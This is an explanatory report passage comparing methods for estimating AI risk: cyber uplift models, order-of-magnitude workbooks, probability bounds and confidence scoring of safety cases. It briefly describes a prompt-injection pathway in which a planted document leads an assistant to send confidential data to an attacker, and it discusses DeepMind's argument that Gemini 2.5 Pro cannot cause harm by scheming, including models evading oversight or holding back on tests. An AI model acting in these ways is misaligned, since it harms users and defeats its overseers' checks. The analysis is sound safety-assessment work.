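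The second explanation concerns the shape of the estimates rather than hacking. The baseline ranges were often wide and stretched towards high values. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ones for attackers with AI. Suppose the baseline for some factor has a best guess of 10 and limits of 0 and 50, which gives a mean of 15. A simulated expert who thinks that AI helps a little answers with a best guess of 11 and limits of 6 and 16, which gives a mean of 11. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by 27%. If this happens to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the expected loss falls by 61%, although all three best guesses went up.

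A more confident estimator can therefore make AI look safer without believing that it is. Comparing medians would not have solved the problem, because the median in this example also falls, from about 14 to 11. The problem extends beyond the two scenarios where it was visible. The team saw the same effect on individual factors in three others, where increases in other factors outweighed it, so the uplift in those scenarios is probably too low as well.

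The team could have avoided much of this by asking how many times higher each factor would be with AI, then multiplying the baseline distribution by the answer. Uncertainty about the baseline would then appear equally in the results with and without AI, and cancel out when one is divided by the other.

### Checking the numbers

To test whether expert review catches mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one baseline and rewrote their justifications to match. The reviewer knew the scenario might contain false values, but not which ones.

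| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the gang's own code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three planted errors, each time in the direction of the original value. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person who had been warned, and two of the reactions were mild. All three errors were in probabilities, where humans and simulated experts already agreed fairly well. Together the errors would have lowered the chance of success by about 40%, which is less than the largest disagreement over a single quantity. Nobody ran a similar test on the number of gangs or the damage.

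Experts can agree and still be wrong, and the team has no data on real losses to check its estimates against, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims often hide successful ones. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before experiments that compare people with and without AI. They also point out that security firms could check an implication of one of the ransomware models, that each gang will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The team expects the increase to be large enough to see. If it doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong, but the cause of any increase will be hard to establish because AI keeps improving while the attacks are being counted.

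The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but considers them useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kind of attack defenders should prepare for first. Even these comparisons need care. Ranking the nine scenarios by uplift would put espionage near the bottom, but it may rank low only because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges.

### Which setting applies now

The "state of the art" setting describes AI as of October 2025. For Cybench, the team started from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran, or about 20 tasks. The team assumed these were the 20 easiest and set the level at the nearest task below that point for which it had estimates.

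For BountyBench, the team used an OpenAI agent that had detected 12.5% of the flaws. The five tasks the agent solved were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's difficulty ranking, so it had failed many supposedly easy tasks and solved some hard ones. The team added up these five ranks, which gives 113, then added the ranks from 1 upwards for as long as the total stayed within 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed the limit, so the team set the level at task 14. Counting solved tasks, as the team did for Cybench, would have put the level at about task 5, while using the hardest task solved would have put it at task 41.

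The setting for human experts also has an inconsistency in its task numbering. The experts had no estimates for task 14, so the team used a nearby task, which it describes as number 13 but lists in its table as number 16. If the table is right, the team's rule should have led it to use task 3, and the human estimates for AI in 2025 are too high.

The October setting is clearly out of date for Cybench. According to AI World, Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated when it released Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos later solved every task on the first attempt. The team had included the "saturated" setting as a hypothetical future, but it now matches current performance.

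Nobody appears to have published a newer Detect score on BountyBench. The table in *Stanford AIMS Lab's BountyBench* covers only ten AI systems and is 28% complete. The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and patch security flaws. The best model scored 80% on it in November. That score can't be converted into a Detect score, because patching can be much easier than detection. The agent that detected 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench patched 90% of them. Still, AI went from solving half of Cybench to solving all of it in a year, so 12.5% is almost certainly far too low for current systems.

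The saturated setting is therefore the better guide for both benchmarks. This is certain for Cybench but a judgement for BountyBench. The model takes a probability for each task as input, so an analyst can set Cybench to its hardest task and reflect the uncertainty about BountyBench by spreading its probability over several levels, with most of it near the top. The missing BountyBench score is the more important one, because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench.

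Moving to the saturated setting also means relying on the estimates the human experts were least certain about, and there is no higher setting. The team had chosen the two benchmarks partly because no model was close to a perfect score, but within months Cybench no longer met that condition. Such rapid saturation is now common. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". To tell today's models apart, the team would have to choose harder tests and question the experts again.

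## Order-of-magnitude bands and probability bounds

SaferAI's smooth curves contain more information than the experts gave. An expert who is 80% sure that a probability lies between 20% and 60% hasn't said how much more likely 70% is than 90%, but the curve assigns a likelihood to both values and the simulation uses those likelihoods. Critics object that using such a distribution assumes knowledge nobody has. One response is to ask experts only for an order of magnitude. Another is to calculate bounds without assuming which values between them are more likely.

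### A workbook built on bands

The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment used order-of-magnitude bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes the center's workbook, a spreadsheet that assessors use to turn a list of hazards into risk scores between 0 and 9.

The list is organised by features of the AI system and its surroundings, so that assessors don't look only at well-known dangers. It covers what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and whom or what it could affect. Assessors take each feature in turn, imagine it as strong as it could plausibly be while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system doing something too well and from one doing it badly. Wisakanto and colleagues preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong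 one, so they chose breadth over depth.

Assessors then trace each pathway to harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards from the harm. A simple version of the calculation is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and the damage in one of six severity levels. The first level starts at one death or $10 million of damage, the second at 20 deaths or $200 million. A table converts each combination into a score:

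| Chance in the period assessed | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
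| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one pathway in the paper, an AI assistant adds outside documents to the information it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker.

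The paper gives no probabilities for this pathway, so the following ones are invented. The assessors are 90% sure that the released version will be able to both read such documents and send data out. They put the chance that someone plants one within a year at 50%. In tests, red-teamers got past the relevant filter 30% of the time, but not every success would expose valuable data, so the assessors put the chance of a $50 million breach at 20%. The product is

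0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

or about one in 11. That falls in the second band, and $50 million is in the first severity level, so the score is 4. The same pathway could lead to a worse breach. If a planted document has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage, the product is 0.009, which also scores 4. A $10 billion breach with a chance of one in 10,000 at the last step scores 3.

The report card shows the highest score in each group of features, which here would be 4 if the assessors found nothing worse, and the highest score overall. It also sorts the results by the kind of damage to society, such as failing infrastructure or public health. A separate log records the assumptions and evidence behind every score. When a team does the assessment, its members estimate separately, discuss large differences, and then use the highest remaining estimate.

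### What the bands lose

In the first severity level, a 0.9% chance scores 3, while a 1.1% chance and a 99% chance both score 4. The severity levels are even wider. Accidents with 41,000 and 3.4 million deaths are both in the fourth level, so they get the same score at the same likelihood.

Bands also lose precision when multiplied. All three probabilities in the example are in the top band, which runs from 10% to 100%. If the assessors had recorded only the bands, the product could lie anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, which covers three bands. To get a usable answer, they had to multiply point estimates and then choose a band. That band hides some false precision, but it does not show how unsure the assessors were. Someone who thought the chance could be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in ten would still end up with a single band. Wisakanto and colleagues leave error bars to future research.

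Taking the highest score stops lower scores from averaging out a serious pathway, but it ignores how many pathways there are. Suppose an assessor finds ten independent pathways to a $50 million breach, each with a 0.5% chance. Each scores 3, so the group scores 3, although the chance of at least one breach is about 5%, which would score 4.

The published scales also contain some slips. No band covers chances between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of 500 million deaths could score either 6 or 0. The fourth severity level starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, but the levels below it count $10 million per death, which would make it $400 billion. The likelihood table gives familiar examples to help assessors judge small chances, but it swaps two poker hands, putting a straight flush (about one in 72,000) in a more likely band than four of a kind (about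 one in 4,200). An assessor who relied on these hands would be off by a factor of ten, as large an error as the bands were meant to allow for. These slips are easy to fix, and the workbook was still an early version in user testing.

### Ignorance and randomness

In May, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more radical proposal, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026). Lohn argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

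Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so the degree of support for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. Seeing those sides would close the gap, and both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

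The same distinction could clarify a dispute about AI. In one forecasting study, a group of sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still agree on how strong the evidence for extinction is:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
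| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

In this case the groups would disagree only about the evidence against extinction and about how much is unknown. The study did not collect these numbers, and the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction. Lohn calculates the implied probability by dividing the evidence for extinction by all the evidence, for and against. This assumes that the unknown part would split in the same proportions as the known part. Nearly all of the concerned group's 25% comes from that assumption. Splitting the unknown part evenly would give 50%.

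Combining experts is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20% certain. If both are simply ignorant about the rest, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

If they instead mean that they are 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen, they partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the others, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 4%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at stating Belief than probability.

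The most useful part of Lohn's proposal, which doesn't need any of these rules, is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Two experts who both say 15% might give very different answers, and a regulator would want to know that. Lohn also accepts that probability often works well for ordinary cyberattacks, because they are common enough to provide statistics. The objection is therefore weaker for SaferAI's baseline of past ransomware attacks than for its estimates of what AI will add.

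### Multiplying bounds

Bounds are simplest when an analyst knows only the lowest and highest possible value of each factor. Suppose the three probabilities in the workbook's formula each lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.001 and multiplying the highest gives 0.125, so the chance of harm must lie between these two numbers. The analyst can't tell from these bounds which values in between are likely.

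To run a simulation instead, the analyst would have to choose a probability distribution for each factor. If the factors are independent and all values between 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the product has a 13% chance of exceeding a limit of 0.05. The chance is 3% if the distributions are log-uniform, meaning that a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4. Both distributions look like neutral ways to express ignorance, and an analyst who knows only the end points has no evidence for preferring either. The bounds don't require this choice, and they hold however strongly the errors are correlated. This matters because small correlations were enough to reverse the decision in the earlier cyberattack example.

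But a developer can't tell from bounds of 0.001 and 0.125 whether the risk is below 0.05, and such bounds widen quickly with each added factor. With ten factors that each range from 0.1 to 0.5, the upper bound is nearly ten million times the lower one. In the cyberattack example, multiplying the ends of the four ranges gives 0.00004 to 0.2 events a year, and the limit of 0.01 falls well inside that range. Even these aren't true bounds, because each input had a 10% chance of lying outside its range.

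Analysts can narrow the result by using bounds only for what they cannot estimate, such as the correlations in that example. If each correlation lies between 0 and 0.5, the exceedance probability is between 18% and 28%. That range is narrow enough to be informative, though the mean could still be on either side of the limit.

### Choosing when the bounds don't settle it

A defender of probability would reply that the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. It can release the model if the upper bound is below the limit, and should not if the lower bound is above the limit. If the limit falls between the bounds, the developer needs an extra rule, such as acting on the worst case.

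Comparing systems only by their worst case can lead to odd choices. Suppose one system has a chance of harm between 0.001 and 0.125, and another has a chance between 0.11 and 0.12. The rule favors the second system, although the first might be more than 100 times safer. One compromise is to take a weighted average of the two bounds. With equal weights, the first system gets 0.063 and fails a limit of 0.05. With 90% of the weight on the lower bound, it gets 0.013 and passes. The weights act as probabilities, and the developer has no more evidence for them than it had for the shape of a distribution.

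This is a good argument that bounds still require judgement, but they do separate the analyst's job from the regulator's. The analyst can report what the evidence rules out, and the regulator can say openly how cautious to be about the rest. In a simulation, some of that caution may depend on a choice of probability curve that the regulator never sees. Acting on the worst case is easier to defend when the choice is whether to delay a release by a month than when both options are dangerous.

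### What the workshop found

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 paper from a workshop with 22 experts, compares the designs of two leading methods for building a full risk model, but does not run them on the same case. Its authors include Lohn and Wisakanto, as well as developers of both methods, so it is not an outside review.

SaferAI's method follows particular attacks step by step. A second method, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. A network can include defenders as well as attackers, and one cause, such as general coding skill, can raise several probabilities at once. But the tables grow quickly, since an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard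 network can't show attackers and defenders continually reacting to each other.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doesn't recommend one method over another, because they serve different purposes. SaferAI's method helps a defender find the step where a safeguard would help most. Jackson and colleagues designed theirs to estimate the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause. The paper adds that two models with different estimates of total damage may still rank safeguards in the same order, whereas enforcing a threshold may require an upper bound.

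The experts broadly agreed that benchmarks alone are not enough, but they disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model can capture more of what happens in an attack, but many participants doubted that the data could support one. Some favoured combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is close to what the workbook requires.

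They were also divided over simulated experts. Some distrusted the method because it had so little validation, while others badly wanted a substitute for human experts because few people understand both AI and a field such as biology. The paper warns of circularity, since a language model would help judge the danger of systems like itself. It also remained unclear whether good general forecasters could replace specialists on technical questions.

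The participants also did not agree on how often to update a model, though most thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision regardless of schedule. The hardest question they left open was how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. They suggested checking parts of it, for example by using a controlled trial to test its estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers. Such a trial could reveal a tenfold error in one factor but could not establish that the list of pathways is complete.

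## Two inability arguments: how doubt accumulates across a safety case

A risk model like SaferAI's produces a number, but most safety cases conclude with a plain statement, such as that a model poses no unacceptable risk. Whoever approves the release will want to know how likely that statement is to be true. Some researchers try to estimate this by giving every claim in the case a probability and combining them from the bottom of the tree to the top. Two published inability arguments are good tests of this method. In one, small doubts about individual claims combine to leave almost no confidence in the conclusion, and in the other, reviewers found a fault that no such calculation would have revealed.

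### A seven-day claim about new kinds of cyberattack

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. The template's top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two of its subclaims are that the system would not help anyone carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

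Nobody can test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues object that the template puts evidence directly under the claim about new attacks, without arguing why the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument, though they made up its details as an illustration and do not call it strong. In their version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, and no new type of attack in the past did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.

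They scored only the seven-day claim, which has three subclaims: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the company takes the AI offline within one day of the case failing. Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side claim, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill, and the side claim is that the drill was realistic. A further side claim is that the three stages follow one another without delay.

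Barrett and colleagues assessed the argument with Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes the aim as a case so well supported that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Assessors first check that the argument is sound, meaning that each claim follows logically from the ones below it and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough to accept. They then look for defeaters, and have to answer each one or accept it as a residual risk. They calculate a probability only after that.

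### Two rules for combining doubts

Suppose a claim is true if all n of its parts are true, and the assessor's confidence in the parts is p₁ to pₙ. If the parts are independent, the confidence in the claim is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the product rule. The sum-of-doubts rule does without independence. The doubt about a part is 1 minus the confidence in it. The chance that at least one part is false can't be more than the sum of the doubts, so the confidence in the claim is at least

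1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

This sum is exact only if no two parts can be false at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say it is exact when the doubts are independent. Two independent parts can still both be false, and the sum counts that case twice.

The scored fragment has seven parts, with invented values:

| Stage | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side claim | Product |
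|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between stages | (none) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a negative number, which they raise to 0. A score of 0 means that these seven values don't guarantee the claim any support, not that the claim is false.

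To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim under the product rule, with equal confidence p in each part, the assessor needs

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

The sum-of-doubts rule allows a total doubt of 0.05, or about 0.007 for each of the seven parts, so each part again needs about 99.3% confidence. The two rules nearly agree here because two parts are rarely both false when the doubts about them are small and independent. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, and one of the seven parts is a forecast that executives will take their product offline within a day.

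Whole safety cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) collects six published cases, including those for a ventilator and the system that protects CERN's particle collider. They cite an average of 110 pieces of evidence. If an assessor were 99.3% confident in each of 110 pieces and had no other doubts, the product rule would give 46% confidence in the whole case, and summing the doubts would give 23%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in every piece.

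Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's own defeaters were to be true. They had a small OpenAI model play 50 experts, who discussed eight of the defeaters over several rounds. The panel gave seven of the eight a probability between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks stay secret and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. The eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, got 19%. If the eight were independent and any one of them were enough to defeat the case, the case would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of holding. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could deal with most of these defeaters through further work. They had tested the method on 100 questions from a forecasting website, where its probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', but those questions were general and not about a safety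 case.

### Parts that depend on one another

The same team and budget might be behind the monitoring, the revisions and the shutdown. A well-run company would then probably manage all three, and a badly run one might manage none. That would make the chance that all the parts hold higher than the product of their separate probabilities. The seven values alone are compatible with any chance from 0 to 60%, which is the confidence in the weakest part.

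Correlated errors raised the estimated risk in the earlier cyberattack example. Here they raise the estimated probability that the claim is true, because the claim fails whether one part is false or several. When errors are correlated, parts tend to be false in the same cases, which leaves more cases in which every part is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby have an answer to the problem of independence. If the assessor judges each part on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, the product is correct whether or not they are independent, since

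P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

An assessor who gives revision 90% might give it 95% assuming that the monitoring works. But experts have to make this harder, conditional judgment for every part, and they can easily slip back into judging each part on its own.

Separate arguments for the same claim work the other way. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for new attacks both in criminals' online chats and in reports that companies' security teams share. Suppose either source would be enough to detect every new attack in time, and the assessor is 60% confident in each. If they fail independently, the confidence that at least one works is

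1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

This raises the score for the whole fragment from 0.17 to 0.24. If attackers who hide from one source also hide from the other, the second source adds nothing. An assessor therefore has to know whether the parts are all needed or back each other up before deciding whether correlation strengthens or weakens the case.

The rules also treat every part as necessary, which isn't true of the seven-day claim. The company would still meet the deadline if detection took two days and revision took four. Suppose, with invented numbers and no side claims, that detection has a 60% chance of taking one day and otherwise takes two. Shutdown has an 80% chance of taking one day and otherwise takes two. Revision has a 45% chance of taking four days, a 45% chance of taking five, and otherwise takes six. The chance that all three stages meet their own deadlines is only 43%, but the chance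 that the total is at most seven days is 63%. A score built from three yes-or-no claims misses this slack, which a simulation of the total time would capture. The slack would not help much against an attack that stayed hidden for weeks, which is the main defeater that Barrett and colleagues raise against the monitoring.

### When a more thorough case scores lower

Under both rules, every added claim lowers the score unless the assessor is certain of it. If the developer had left out the side claim about delays between stages, the product would have been 0.22 instead of 0.17. A delay would have been just as likely, but the calculation would have treated it as impossible. A regulator that demanded a minimum score would reward developers for omitting such claims.

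A longer argument can also deserve more confidence than a short one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's aviation example, engineers can compare less critical software directly with its high-level requirements, but for critical software they must also write detailed requirements in between and check both steps. If the single large step deserves 80% confidence and each smaller step 95%, the longer argument gets 90%. If the numbers don't reflect such an improvement, assessors may multiply them by an adjustment factor. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, which makes assessments hard to compare.

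Comparisons within one case are more reliable. Barrett and colleagues estimate that answering the defeater about hidden attacks would raise the fragment's score from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the one about executives who ignore the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 0.20. This comparison is useful to a developer who has time to answer only one of them, even if both scores are far too low. The full ranking is less convincing. It adds each defeater's gain (0.08 and 0.03) to the probability that the defeater is right (0.75 and 0.65), then divides by the effort needed. The gains are so small compared with the probabilities that swapping the gains would not change the order.

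In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed these rules for Assurance 2.0, wrote that they no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always very low at the top of the tree and hardly reflect the argument. Their new method uses a different formula for each kind of step, depending on why the claim has several subclaims. Some subclaims cover different circumstances. Others deal with the same circumstances in different ways, as when engineers both run a program and analyse its code, and confidence may then rise on the way up the tree. The old rules remain for the steps that they fit. This answers much of the criticism above, but the assessor must classify every step correctly before doing any arithmetic.

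### Google DeepMind's scheming argument

A developer's own inability argument has a different shape. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They reason as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running, and the stealth of a top human.
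2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm in this way.

Threat modelling and published research support the theory in step 1, and tests support step 2. Step 2 holds if the model lacks at least one of stealth and awareness, so it can still be true if one set of tests is wrong, but the theory has no such backup. If an assessor were 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness, and thought the two independent, they would be 96% confident in step 2.

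*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on how six outsiders examined the argument. Each worked one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. The reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid adopting one another's opinions. They then mapped ways the model could cause harm, checked the logic of every step, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. Unlike METR in its review of Anthropic's report, they had little contact with the developer. The developer clarified the top claim at the start and could comment on a draft.

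The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and for being open about possible defeaters. But they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and some of their complaints are that the case doesn't follow the conventions of Bloomfield's own method. Those complaints matter less than the missing definitions. The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which includes any incident with losses above $1 billion. It also doesn't state whether "internal deployment" means a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, so nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a claim about it.

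### How much the test results support

The reviewers weighed the test results by confirmation, which means asking how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The answer determines how far the assessor's opinion should move:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

DeepMind tested whether the model could get round oversight unnoticed, and whether it could use knowledge of its own situation to remove limits placed on it. The model did poorly on both sets of tests. The reviewers found that the results moderately support the narrow claims that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth or these kinds of situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that the model lacks these abilities in real use, and the safety case needs those broader claims.

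An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an assessor starts with 80% confidence in each of the narrow and broad claims about stealth, or odds of 4 to 1. A model that could do the tasks reliably would rarely have failed them, so the poor results might be eight times as likely if the narrow claim is true. That raises the odds of the narrow claim to 32 to 1, or 97%. But a model that is stealthy in real use might well fail the same tests, because it had poorer tools or less time than in real use, or because it held back. If the results are only 1.5 times as likely when the broad claim is true, the odds of that claim rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

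A developer could attribute that 86% confidence to its tests, although confidence was already 80% before anyone ran them. Assurance 2.0 therefore has assessors consider how much the evidence changed confidence, as well as the final figure. A further test adds the most support when its result would be unlikely, given the earlier results, if the claim were false. DeepMind's stealth tests overlap, so the reviewers counted them as fewer independent pieces of evidence than there were tests.

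The reviewers chose not to publish likelihood ratios because they thought the inputs were too subjective, and because their main dispute with DeepMind was about whether the tests measure the right thing. Instead, they used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who did this part of the work found that it made them examine the evidence from new angles, but that its results were not directly useful. Readers also can't tell how far apart "moderate" and "weak" are, just as they can't with Anthropic's "low" and "very low".

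### Counterexamples to the theory

The most damaging finding concerns step 1. DeepMind argues that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers looked for cases in which someone had caused severe harm without any stealth, and found two:

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate puts the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
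- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both cases, a single change passed through a trusted channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that getting a harmful change approved on purpose may take more skill than making a mistake. But a harmful change that looks like a mistake may not need the stealth of a top human, and the CrowdStrike outage alone refutes the general statement about oversight.

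The support for that statement was already thin. DeepMind labels it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, in which DeepMind says that oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. In one of their counter-cases, the reviewers dispute the analogy with employees because AI systems work faster, produce more than people can check, and can make the same mistake across many copies at once. They add that human checkers get tired and come to trust the machine.

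No method of combining scores would have exposed this fault, because the theory's probability is one of the inputs. Suppose DeepMind had given step 1, the theory, a confidence of 95% and step 2 the 96% from the example above. The product is 91%. Someone who has thought about CrowdStrike might cut the confidence in the theory to 50%, which makes the product 48%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. More tests of the model would barely help, since even perfect evidence for step 2 would raise the score only to 50%.

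The cyber fragment has a less obvious fault of the same kind. The seven days it allows for taking the AI offline include the time to detect the attack, but its $1 billion limit on past damage counts only the seven days after detection. An attack could therefore do enormous damage before anyone noticed it without contradicting the historical claim. An assessor who was 99% confident in each claim could multiply them and get 98% for an argument that doesn't rule out such an attack.

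This is an old problem with such scores. Rushby (2017) describes a NASA study in which Graydon and Holloway took 12 proposals for quantifying confidence, altered the proposers' own examples, and got implausible results from every proposal. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a safety case as a collection of evidence without accounting for its logic.

Another of the reviewers' counter-cases is that tests of a finished model, however good, aren't enough to justify its release. Feakins and colleagues make the same criticism of AI safety cases in general. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing it against bird strikes is just one step. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because the developer found no problem with it. If they are right, many of these cases lack whole branches of argument,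 and scoring the existing branches wouldn't reveal what is missing.

### Soundness first, and the case for numbers anyway

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that soundness has to come first. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that have passed the logical check. Even then, they consider the absolute values unreliable, because the scores depend on experts' opinions of the evidence, which vary greatly, and the rules for combining them are generic. They use the numbers mainly to find weak spots and to decide where a less critical system can rely on cheaper evidence. The DeepMind reviewers followed this advice and did not assess confidence, because they had found unanswered defeaters.

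Most practitioners seem even more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. That person had found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities for a Bayesian network.

People who want numbers can reply that without them, safety cases often rely on vague words. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, but they also cite NASA's confident figures before the loss of Challenger as a counterexample. Scoring every claim also prevents a developer from skipping the awkward ones. If DeepMind had needed to assign a probability to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, someone might have thought of the CrowdStrike outage. This is a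 good reason to ask for the probabilities, but not to trust the figure that comes from multiplying them.

A decision-maker also needs some figure for confidence to get from a safety case to a risk. If a system without dangerous faults never causes a disaster, then

P(disaster) = P(disaster if faulty) × (1 − confidence that it has no such fault)

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to a nuclear protection system. If tests show that a faulty system would fail at most once in 100 demands, and the safety case gives 90% confidence that the system has no faults, the chance of failure is at most one in 1,000 per demand. So 90% confidence is useful when there is separate evidence about what happens if the case is wrong. For an AI model, the equivalent is evidence about how likely a catastrophe is if the model does have the dangerous ability, and developers have little of it.

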